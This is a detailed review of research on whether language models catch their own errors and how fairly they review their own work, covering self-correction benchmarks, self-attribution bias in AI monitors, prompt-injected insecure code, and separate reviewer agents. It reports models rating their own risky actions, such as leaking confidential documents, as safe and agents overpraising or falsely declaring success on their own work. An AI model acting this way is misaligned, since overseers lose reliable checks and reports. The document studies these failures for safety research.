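Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic account in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered one detail, for instance changing a 30% discount to 50%, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

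| Model | GSM8K, unaltered (% right) | GSM8K, altered start (% right) | MATH-500, unaltered (% right) | MATH-500, altered start (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
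| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues stress that models without special training can recover. The two 70B-class models recovered on more than 40% of the problems. Some corrected themselves explicitly, as when Llama wrote that the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2, not 1.5. Others returned to the right number without mentioning the error. But every model except R1 lost a lot of accuracy, and the three smallest recovered on only about 10% of arithmetic problems.

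The position of the error partly explains the difference from Tsui's results. In Tsui's examples the planted text already states a wrong answer, so the model has to reopen a finished solution. Silver and colleagues interrupted the solution early, so the model had to keep working, and the altered detail often contradicted a figure in the question. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B recovered in 54.0% of cases in Silver and colleagues' test and in 15.4% on Tsui's PRM800K-SC, although Tsui's problems also differed in that a model had already failed to solve them.

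The two studies' results on school arithmetic are more similar than their titles suggest. Llama 3.3 70B lost 55% of its normal accuracy in the experiment by Silver and colleagues, and its blind spot on GSM8K-SC was 0.69. The two figures have different baselines, however. Silver and colleagues compared recovery from an error with solving the problem from scratch. They never put the error in a user's message, so their experiment cannot confirm or refute the blind spot.

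They also found that QwQ's ability to recover depended on whose text it was continuing. On GSM8K, it reached 66.4% when continuing an altered start of its own, but only 24.0% when Llama 3.1 405B had written the start. Like Qwen3, it corrected itself far more when the text was in the style in which it had learned to make corrections.

### A mathematical account that does not hold up

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), by Petrova and Vejsiu of the European University of Tirana, presents a theory of the blind spot with proofs and experiments. The theory describes how a small disturbance in a model's activations grows or shrinks from one token to the next. The spectral radius, $\rho$, summarises this growth. A disturbance can keep growing if $\rho$ is above 1 and dies away if $\rho$ is below 1. The central claim is that a blind spot arises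 exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1.

"Wait" is supposed to work when its strength exceeds a threshold:

$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This formula has a meaningful value only when $\rho$ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that for models with a blind spot, the threshold is "vacuous" and reinforcement learning must reduce $\rho$ first. Tsui, however, found that "Wait" works on such models without any training. To reproduce that finding, Petrova and Vejsiu use $\rho = 0.95$, which by their own criterion describes a model without a blind spot.

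The data are no more convincing, so the account adds no usable evidence about the cause. Petrova and Vejsiu report a baseline blind spot of 64.5% for four models, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 mostly different models. Another of their tables gives the four as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. They also give 89.3% as the rate at which "Wait" triggers a correction, but in Tsui's paper that figure is the reduction in the blind spot. They even describe their improvement as consistent with a "+0.5–2% guideline for theoretical papers", though a measurement shouldn't need to satisfy such a guideline.

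### What "Wait" can replace in a review

When a model has no built-in reasoning, adding the word "Wait" to the end of its output gives much of the improvement in error correction that comes from moving the error into a user's message. The model also keeps the instructions and history that a new conversation might lack. A programmer who runs an open model could therefore add "Wait" as a quick first check before sending the work to a separate reviewer.

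This remedy removes nothing from the context. The model still sees its earlier answer, which in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues raised Gemma's confidence, along with the long conversation and any mistaken assumptions in it. Song suggests that a new session removes the trigger for the blind spot by presenting the work as outside input, but did not measure the blind spot directly. Tsui's results make this plausible for ordinary models but less so for reasoning models, for which any advantage of a new session would have to come mainly from the other things it changes.

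"Wait" also has to begin the model's own continuation. Someone using a closed model through a chat window can only type it as a new message, which is an ordinary request to look again. The model then produces a revised answer, which may not mention that there was a mistake.

A developer who moves work to a new conversation for review could lose much of the benefit by telling the reviewer that the work is already reliable. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat a memory note as true and not verify it, the model adopted the note's wrong claim in 70% of cases, up from 3.3%.

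## Rating the same action in the same conversation and in a new one

Tsui's benchmark measured whether models correct an error when nobody asks them to check, whereas a reviewer has to give a verdict, such as a score for a piece of code or a decision to approve it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Dipika Khullar, Jack Hopkins, Rowan Wang and Fabien Roger asked models to rate the same code, or the same action on a computer, both in the conversation where it was produced and in a new one. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate something more favourably when its place in the conversation implies that the model produced it.

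### Three ways to ask for a rating

The code experiments used patches, which are sets of changes to a program. The researchers asked for a rating in one of three ways:

1. In a new conversation, the user's message describes the problem, presents "a proposed code patch" and asks the model to rate it.
2. In the next turn, the patch stands in the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch".
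3. In the same turn, a single request asks the model to write a patch and then rate it.

All three prompts use the same scale. A patch that doesn't address the problem scores 1 or 2, and one that should pass every test scores 9 or 10.

The new conversation includes both the problem and the patch, so the fresh reviewer sees the request, unlike in Song's comparison, where it sees only the work. The same-turn prompt refers to "your patch", which explicitly identifies the author. The next-turn prompt only implies authorship, so it is the cleaner comparison with the new conversation.

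### Tasks and models

The main code task uses SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that many patches would be faulty. Each model wrote one patch per problem, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked. The other main tasks have no objective answer key, so their results can show that ratings changed but not whether they became less accurate.

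For a second code task, the researchers hid comments in the program files that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and encouraged insecure code, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, then asked the model how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

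Two other tasks involved actions on a computer. The first had 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and the researchers supplied the action. In the second, models chose their own actions as a company's email assistant. They faced the threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The simpler tasks included multiple-choice questions and short stories about moral dilemmas from Reddit.

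Khullar and colleagues count ten models but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two open GPT-OSS models. GPT-4o is missing from their ranking, which may explain the difference. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier.

### How the ratings changed

The ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly in the new conversation, but less well in the conversation that had produced the patch. The table gives the AUROC for patches by the rating model and for patches by another model.

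| Where the model gave its rating | Its own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | not given |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When a model rated its own patches, it ranked a faulty one above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs if it rated them in a new conversation, 8 if it rated them in the next turn of the same conversation, and 11 if it rated them in the same turn.

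It is unclear which model gave these ratings. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two columns come from different raters, which could explain some of the gap between them. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 in the first column does not come from a change of rater, because in either account one model rated its own patches throughout.

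Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the AUROC fell. A uniform rise would have left the AUROC unchanged, and a developer could have offset it by requiring a higher score for approval. Changing the cut-off can't correct a less accurate ranking.

The 0.99 may not be typical of other raters. Khullar and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, *Self-attribution bias: When AI monitors go easy on themselves*, includes a chart of how models rated one another's patches. A commenter noticed that almost every model seemed to score GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and asked whether models were just poor judges of this code.

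In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted comment when the patch's position in the conversation implied that they had written it. The paper's text gives this ratio but not the two approval rates, and a rise from 2% to 10% would matter much less than one from 15% to 75%. Every patch in this task was insecure, so it could not measure how often models wrongly rejected sound patches.

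The planted comments may also account for part of the increase. In the original conversation, the model could still see a note, apparently from a maintainer, that seemed to justify the insecure code. The published prompts cover only the correctness task, so it is unclear whether the new conversation also included the altered files. If it didn't, the reviewer there would not have seen the misleading note or the signs that it was the author. Removing the note would be an advantage of fresh-context review, but a separate one from hiding authorship.

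An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports risk ratings for 65 high-risk computer actions, such as clicking a phishing link. The average rating was 82 out of 100 when models judged an action in isolation. It fell to 61, a drop of about 20 points, when they rated the action one turn after the researchers had made them take it. Ratings given in the same turn as the action fell by about 16 points.

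Two features of the computer scenarios could affect the size of this drop. The model first rated an action it might take and later rated one already taken, so the timing changed along with the apparent author. The researchers also left out cases where the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or replaced the action with a safer one. The models in those cases may have been the most critical of the action, so leaving them out probably makes the average bias look larger.

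Some individual ratings reversed. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The multiple-choice questions included a check on whether models raise every rating the second time. The models rated all the options, chose one and then rated all of them again. The ratings rose mainly for the option they had chosen. In the 2025 version, models became highly confident in their choices on 1,000 invented questions for which none of the options was right.

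Khullar and colleagues also found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias also appeared when a model had reasoned before writing the patch and the researchers had removed that reasoning from the conversation. Discarding the reasoning trace within the same conversation therefore does not fully remove the bias.

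### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, typically from people or other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it for every model. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the bias was often weak or absent on such examples and strongest when models rated their own output.

The models also rated patches written by each of the others. Putting a patch in the rater's earlier turn raised its rating most when the rater had written it. This makes two simpler explanations less likely: that the new-conversation prompt merely sounded more critical, and that any text in an assistant's turn received a higher score. Either would produce about as large a gap for other models' patches.

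In the new conversation, models were little more lenient towards their own patches than towards those of other models. Authorship mattered mainly when a model rated code in the conversation where it appeared as the model's own. This is encouraging for fresh-context review by the same model, although the result concerns how generous the ratings were, not whether the reviewer noticed every kind of error.

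A test on fixed examples can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong cut-off. Suppose a reviewer rates ten faulty patches by another model 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. Rejecting everything rated 5 or lower catches nine of them, so the developer adopts that rule. If the reviewer then rates its own faulty patches two points higher, which the original test could not show, the same ten ratings become 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9, and the rule catches only five.

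Some fixed examples did reveal the bias. The computer scenarios used actions supplied by the researchers, and ratings still shifted substantially. The results for ready-made essays about moral dilemmas are hard to interpret. In the 2025 version, 57% of next-turn ratings were more favourable than the original rating and 15% were less favourable. Yet the same paper's ranking labels seven out of ten models as more critical of essays attributed to them. The signs in that ranking may be reversed, since a lower harmfulness score is more favourable.

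G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, partly explain why a model would treat its own text differently from another model's text in the same place. They measured entropy, which is low when a model gives one next word nearly all the probability and high when it spreads probability across many words. Llama 3.1 70B read answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts, presented as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn or without any role.

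Its entropy was lowest for its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The pattern held when each of the five models read the others' answers. The version of Llama trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant, showed almost no difference between its own answers and the rest.

The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. It seems to arise partly from how unexpected the text is to the model. A model has an internal signal of how unexpected the latest word was, and entropy rose when G. and Lindsey artificially raised that signal. Little in a model's own text is unexpected to it, so it stays confident as it reads.

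This may explain why planted text is a poor substitute for a model's own work. Even when another model's answer is placed in the assistant's turn, the model reading it still makes predictions as it would for unfamiliar text. The link to lenient reviewing is still an inference, because G. and Lindsey measured certainty about the next word and did not ask for ratings. They also tested models that are well behind the current best.

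Khullar and colleagues advise against relying mainly on fixed examples when a reviewer is prompted by a follow-up question in the same conversation. Such a question is easy to add and takes little extra compute because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. They suggest copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation instead. This would keep the history a reviewer might need while presenting it as outside material. They did not test this in long sessions, and their tasks were short and simple, so their results cannot show how the bias develops over a day's work with a coding assistant.

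### Saying who wrote the work

The bias could come from where the work appears in the conversation or from the model's belief about who wrote it. To separate the two, Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the stated author. They told the models that they had written the patch themselves, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when a model rated a patch in the same conversation where it had written it.

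Half a point is small but may not be zero. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested authorship labels on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had chosen sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 pre-written sentences, so a judge could not recognise an author by its style. The judges first rated the sets without labels. The researchers then paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated almost equally, and labelled each in turn as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

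The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it. The actual source of the selection made no measurable difference. An increase of 0.43 points is about 7% of the length of the scale, and half a point out of ten is about 5%, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Khullar and colleagues looked for an effect as large as the one from the conversation and did not find it, while Chae and colleagues found a consistent effect, which was all they were looking for.

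The labels affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher ratings to work labelled as its own but rated work labelled as another model's about the same as unlabelled work. GPT-5.5 did not change its ratings for work labelled as its own but rated work labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the self-label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 out of 10 and slightly lowered the feasibility rating. Neither task has right answers, so the study cannot show which ratings were more accurate, but it does give developers a reason to leave authorship out of review requests.

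A label had a much larger effect in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring a visible first answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. The answer stayed in the conversation where the model's own reply had been, and the next user message said it came from "another LLM". The two studies therefore tested labels in different places.

| Where the work stands | Prompt says the model wrote it | Prompt says another model wrote it |
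|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | Ratings close to those without a label (Khullar and colleagues) | Ratings close to those without a label (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Model's own earlier turn | Model favours its answer (Kumaran and colleagues) | No sign of the bias (Kumaran and colleagues) |

The first row shows that telling a model it wrote something is not enough to create the large bias in a new conversation, but it doesn't show whether a statement about authorship could remove the bias from the original conversation. The second row shows that, at least for Gemma, an answer's position is not enough to create the bias when the prompt denies that the model wrote it. That result doesn't establish whether calling work the model's own would matter anywhere else.

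Both results would make sense if a model assumes that work in its own turn is its own unless something contradicts that. A bare claim of authorship in a new conversation would then have little to support it, while a denial in the old conversation would remove that assumption. However, this explanation combines two quite different experiments. Khullar and colleagues measured several models' risk ratings of whole patches. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often one small model changed a single-letter answer, and their prompts differed in more than the author's name.

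A direct test would leave a patch in the turn where the model wrote it, tell the model that another model wrote it, and ask for a rating. Khullar and colleagues may have come close to this. According to an appendix, raters in their cross-model trials were told that a different model wrote the output, but the main text presents these trials as varying the actual author. If the appendix is accurate, some of the drop in bias on other models' work could be due to the label, as it was for Gemma, and the evidence that models respond to their own text would be weaker.

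G. and Lindsey provide some evidence that implied and stated authorship work differently inside a model. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply. It could often tell, apparently by comparing the reply with what it would have said to that request. When they replaced the model's stored representation of the request after the reply was complete, its report changed. The part of the replacement related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the report, while the rest reproduced the whole change. The process that lets a model report on authorship is therefore at least partly separate from the one that makes it more confident in its own text. They did not test how either process affects a review.

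If describing the work as somebody else's can replace a new conversation, a developer could keep the history and ask a cheaper follow-up question. So far the evidence for this comes from a test of one small model choosing between two latitudes, whereas moving the code to a new conversation improved the ranking of real patches.

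## Four ways of reviewing the same code and documents, compared

A reviewer can rate faulty work more harshly without finding more of the faults. In Tae-Eun Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work in four ways, and Song counted the planted errors that each review found. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for a new session that saw only the work, but Song's later correction removed most of that advantage.

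### The work and the planted errors

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts from fixed prompts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a problem that would appear in the intended setting, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. Of the 150 errors, 30 were critical, 60 major and 60 minor.

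One module counts business days. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so a weekend test should check for 5 or more. The planted version checks for 6 or more, so the function counts Saturdays as working days. The planted error in one of the presentation scripts credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways:

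- **Same session, once.** After the conversation that produced the work, the user asks the model to verify it.
- **Same session, second look.** After that review, the user says that something may have been missed and asks the model to check again, focusing on parts it had not mentioned.
- **New session with the request.** A new instance sees the original prompt and the work.
- **New session with the work alone.** A new instance sees only the work.

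The prompts covered facts, consistency, fitness for the setting, possible misunderstandings and completeness, which are the five types of planted error. Each kind of review ran three times on every piece, for 360 sessions in all.

### The scoring rule

A program compared each reported problem with the planted errors in that piece and gave it a score:

$$\text{score} = L + 4k + t$$

$L$ is 3 if the report gives the exact line of the error, 1 if it gives a line within five lines of the error, and 0 otherwise. $k$ is the share of the answer key's words that appear in the report, and $t$ is 1 if the report gives the right type of error. A score of 2 or more counts as finding the error.

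This rule can credit a reviewer that missed the error. A complaint about a variable name on the faulty line scores 3, and a report four lines away with the right type label scores 2 even if it shares no words with the key. The rule can also miss a correct report, because one that describes the error in different words and gives no line number scores at most 1. Song did not check the matches by hand.

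### Results and the correction

The table gives the corrected results. Song calculated precision, recall and F1 for each session and then averaged them, so the F1 figures differ slightly from those calculated from average precision and recall.

| Review | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
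| Same session, second look | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| New session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| New session with the work alone | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

A single review in the same session and a review in a new session given only the work each found about 1.4 of the five errors in a piece. The new session scored 1.5 points higher in F1 because fewer of its reports matched none of the errors, although its recall was slightly lower.

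The first version reported that reviewing the work alone beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only run 1, the one run in which that review scored highest. In run 2, the single same-session review was ahead by 3.6 points. In run 3, reviewing the work alone scored lowest of the three kinds of review remaining in the analysis. Its reviewers found 56 of the planted errors in run 1, but only 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3, on the same work.

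Song then audited the session records. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of reported problems appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them, so he excluded the run. It was also that review's worst run, and excluding it raised the average F1 from about 24.5 to 27.1.

The second version used the average of the remaining runs. Each p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of review were equally good.

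| Work alone compared with | First version (run 1 only) | Second version (average of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Same session, second look | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| New session with the request | 0.004 | 0.057 |

Only the advantage over a second look in the same session survived. The advantage over a single same-session review disappeared, but not solely because of the exclusion. Song reports that with the excluded run restored, that comparison has a p-value of 0.021, which is not significant after adjusting for nine comparisons.

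The remaining difference may be partly due to the instructions. The second-look prompt told the model to focus on what it had not yet mentioned, so a model that followed it would leave out the errors it had already reported. Recall fell from 28.3% in a single review to 22.7% in the second look, which suggests that the score counted only the second list. If so, the comparison penalises the second look for following the prompt.

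The experiment used 30 pieces of work, and its results varied widely between runs. It could easily miss a real advantage of a few points, so it does not show that the two sessions are equally good.

### What the same-session reviewer saw

Song ran the reviews through the agent tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which hands each task to a new instance. In the prompts, the same-session review comes after the conversation that produced the work, but Song does not explain how that conversation reached the reviewer, and nobody recorded the prompts these sessions actually received.

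It is also unclear which version of the work was in that conversation. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation would have contained the version without them. The specified review prompt then pastes the version with errors into the user's message. If the sessions ran that way, the same-session reviewer could compare the faulty version with the original.

Song suggested that the self-correction blind spot partly explains the new session's advantage. But the specified prompts put the errors in a user's message in both kinds of session, which would remove most of the blind spot from the comparison. The reviewing instance also had not made the errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found that models' leniency towards their own work was often weak on material that somebody else had prepared. Song's experiment may therefore understate how badly a model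 reviews its own mistakes.

The conversations were probably short as well. A fixed prompt produced each piece, so the history may have been one request and one answer, much shorter than the 50,000-token working sessions that Song describes as typical. In that case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a long context.

The raw model output is also missing for all four kinds of review, because the session that launched the reviews transcribed their findings into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song calls the remaining records unverified. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model tested, and it wrote the code and documents, planted the errors and carried out the reviews.

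### Language and the matching program

Song's two accounts of the reviews' language differ. In the paper on the experiment, Song says that both same-session reviews were in Korean and both new-session reviews in English. In the later audit, Song found that 20 of the 30 work-alone reviews in run 1 were in English and that the other reviews were mostly in Korean.

The language of the review varied with the kind of session, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The answer key is in Korean, so an English report shares few words with it and depends on naming the right line to match. That would understate the new session's advantage. But Claude may also reason better in English, and then some of the new session's score would come from the language rather than the missing conversation.

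Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, repeated the work-alone review on the same pieces, with Korean prompts and a matching program that handles Korean word endings better. Between 94% and 96% of the output was in Korean. The average F1 rose from 28.6 to 37.6 and recall from 27.1% to 52.9%. Song attributes the rise to the new matching program, because rescoring the original reviews with it gave similar values.

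The change also reordered the types of work:

| Type of work | F1, original experiment | F1, Korean prompts and new matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 35.4 |
| Tutorials | 24.5 | 44.6 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 32.8 |

The reviewer that saw only the work did best on code in the original results, but best on tutorials after the change. A scoring change that nearly doubles recall matters more than a 1.5-point gap between two kinds of review. *More Rounds, More Noise* includes no same-session review, so it can't show whether the gap would grow, shrink or reverse under the new program.

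Findings that reviewers labelled as more severe were more likely to match a planted error. Song reports that reviewers in the four arrangements labelled 54.5% of their correct findings major or critical, compared with 28.2% of their unmatched ones. By my calculation from Song's counts, about 56% of critical findings matched a planted error, compared with 33% of major findings and 18% of minor ones.

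### A second look in a new session

*More Rounds, More Noise* also tested whether a second new session should review the work. In one arrangement, two new sessions each reviewed the work alone, and Song pooled their findings. In another, the second reviewer also saw questions that followed from the first review. In a third, the second reviewer saw those questions along with answers from a new instance standing in for the author. Each piece of work contained five planted errors, and the table gives averages per piece.

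| Review | Planted errors found | False reports | Repeated finds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new session | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Two, with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Two, separate | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

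Song concludes that one review is best, because the second added many more false reports than real errors. When the two reviews ran in separate sessions, the second found 0.43 new errors per piece and added 4.47 false reports. Song's explanation is that a model asked for errors will report some, even when it has already found most of those it can find.

The F1 scores exaggerate the disadvantage of using two sessions, however, because they count a repeated report of an error as a mistake, and two separate reviewers report many of the same errors. If the duplicates were merged, the averages in the table would give an F1 of about 0.41 for one session and 0.35 for two, roughly half the original gap. Someone reviewing code where a missed error has serious consequences might accept the extra false reports in exchange for higher recall.

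Song also used the extra sessions to run three separate reviews, keeping only the findings that at least two of them shared. The resulting F1 of 0.393 was well above that of the question-and-answer arrangement, but only slightly above that of a single review.

Showing a second reviewer the discussion also drew criticism away from the work, and in one trial three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers instead. Song then told reviewers not to criticise the discussion, which lowered false reports in the pilot only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

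A second reviewer that sees the first one's conclusions may accept them all. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave a new instance of Claude the findings from a review of three of the same pieces and asked it to confirm or reject each one. It confirmed all 15, as did a third instance. The F1 stayed at 0.329, which implies that only about five of the findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real faults that were not on the list, but the extra checks removed no false reports.

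### Giving a new reviewer the request

In Song's experiment, new sessions given the original request and the work scored 23.8, while those given only the work scored 28.6. An ideal reviewer would do at least as well with the request as without it. The difference is uncertain, though, because the corrected p-value was 0.057 and the sessions with the request scored higher in run 3.

Song later repeated the comparison with reviewers from other companies:

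| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 with the work alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |

Song did not test these differences for significance. Eight of the 14 failed sessions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing the work alone. Counting failed sessions as reviews that found nothing cuts that model's gain from 3.0 points to 0.9.

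Song suggests that a reviewer who has the request checks whether the work complies with it and pays less attention to faults in the work itself. The request also had little chance to help in this test, because a reviewer can spot a wrong weekday number or a contradiction between two paragraphs without it, and the answer key gives no credit for noticing that the original work departed from the user's wishes.

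*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) used software tasks with an external grader to compare a coding agent that rechecked its own work with one that revised its work using a separate critic's comments. Rechecking brought limited gains for its cost. The separate critic brought consistent gains on two of three benchmarks, adding 13% to 25% to the cost on one of them and at most 4% on the other.

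In one task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program and checked its version on valid and invalid transactions, which all passed. The critic tried a case the agent had overlooked and found a difference in how the program formatted numbers. The agent fixed it and passed the grader, whereas the same agent without a critic declared success but failed the grader.

The study recommends giving the critic the task requirements and the changes, but not the agent's full working record. Adding the record did not consistently improve results, and it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on two benchmarks. Because the critic was low-cost, it may have differed from the agent in more than context.

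### Giving a new reviewer the working record

A coding agent's working record contains the request, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their output. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this record helps a separate reviewer. Three models each completed 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all 339 results in new sessions through two review programs. It saw the code and the changes in every session, but had the record in only some of them.

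In one task, an agent added a new data conversion path to a Python library that lets programmers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in its record that the new path would still call those functions. The reviewer tested this assumption by registering a function that always returned 999. The old path returned 999 and the new one returned 1, so the assumption was wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 882 review comments in the answer key by comparing each result with a hidden reference solution. The table gives recall averaged over the two review programs, with a separate column for code that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

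| What the reviewer had | Code by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash (recall, %) | Code by GPT-5.6 Sol (recall, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and changes only | 26.3 | 16.5 |
| Full record | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| Request and messages, without commands and output | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| Record, with notes of the reviewer's own choosing | 33.0 | 17.6 |
| Record, with questions linked to specific events in it | 36.2 | 18.7 |
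| Code first, then the record | 31.2 | 18.9 |

On average, the full record raised recall from 23.0% with the code alone to 25.9%, though reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. Recall was higher when the record was selected or organised, reaching 30.4% with the questions linked to events. Reviewers given those questions matched about a third more of the key's comments than reviewers with the code alone but reported only 2.5% more problems, so the gain did not come from flagging more.

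When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code written by the same model, the full record appeared to lower recall, but only by two of the 185 comments in the key with one review program and by one comment with the other. The other arrangements helped with this code, but less than with the other models' code.

Luo and colleagues did not test a same-session reviewer, so their results cannot show whether a new session reviews better than the original one. They also cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the task description, because reviewers given only the code saw neither. The key may favour reviewers who saw the description, since GPT-5.6 Sol had it when writing the key's comments. The same model also did the reviews and judged which comments matched.

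Even so, the study counts against the idea that a reviewer does better the less it knows. A new instance can test the author's claims, as in the conversion example, without continuing the conversation in which the author made them.

Removing history also has mixed effects when a model revises its work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) had models revise text repeatedly to meet exact requirements such as a word count, with precise feedback after each draft. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback made the models more likely to stop returning to the same failed versions, by 42.2 points for a Llama model and 49.2 for GLM, but most revisions still failed. Across nine other combinations of model and task, the effect ranged from 36.0 points better to 60.6 points worse.

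## Separate reviewers in coding systems

In Song's corrected results, reviewing in a new session had only a small and uncertain advantage over a single review in the original session. Companies that sell coding agents have adopted separate reviewers anyway, and Anthropic, Cognition and OpenAI have each described one. Unlike the experiments, their reports cover real software and work that lasts for hours, but they mostly lack the relevant control, in which the same model reviews the same work in the session that produced it.

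### An evaluator that uses the finished program

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents building whole applications lost track of long tasks. When asked to judge their own work, the agents also praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This overpraise was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good. The engineer therefore gave the judging to a separate agent.

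The first version made web pages. The engineer wrote criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and gave them to both agents. The generator built a page, and the evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked through it, scored it and wrote a critique for the next attempt. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. The pages generally improved, although the engineer sometimes preferred a page from a middle round to the last one. Even the first page, built before any critique, was better than a page built without the criteria, so some of the gain came from the criteria themselves.

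The version for whole applications added a planner. All three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It leaves out technical detail, because a wrong detail would carry through into the code.
2. The generator picks one feature and proposes what it will build and how to check it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract".
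3. The generator writes the feature, checks it and hands it over.
4. The evaluator uses the running application as a customer would and also tests the server and database behind it. It compares the behaviour with the contract and scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.
5. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the feature fails. The generator gets a detailed list of faults to fix.

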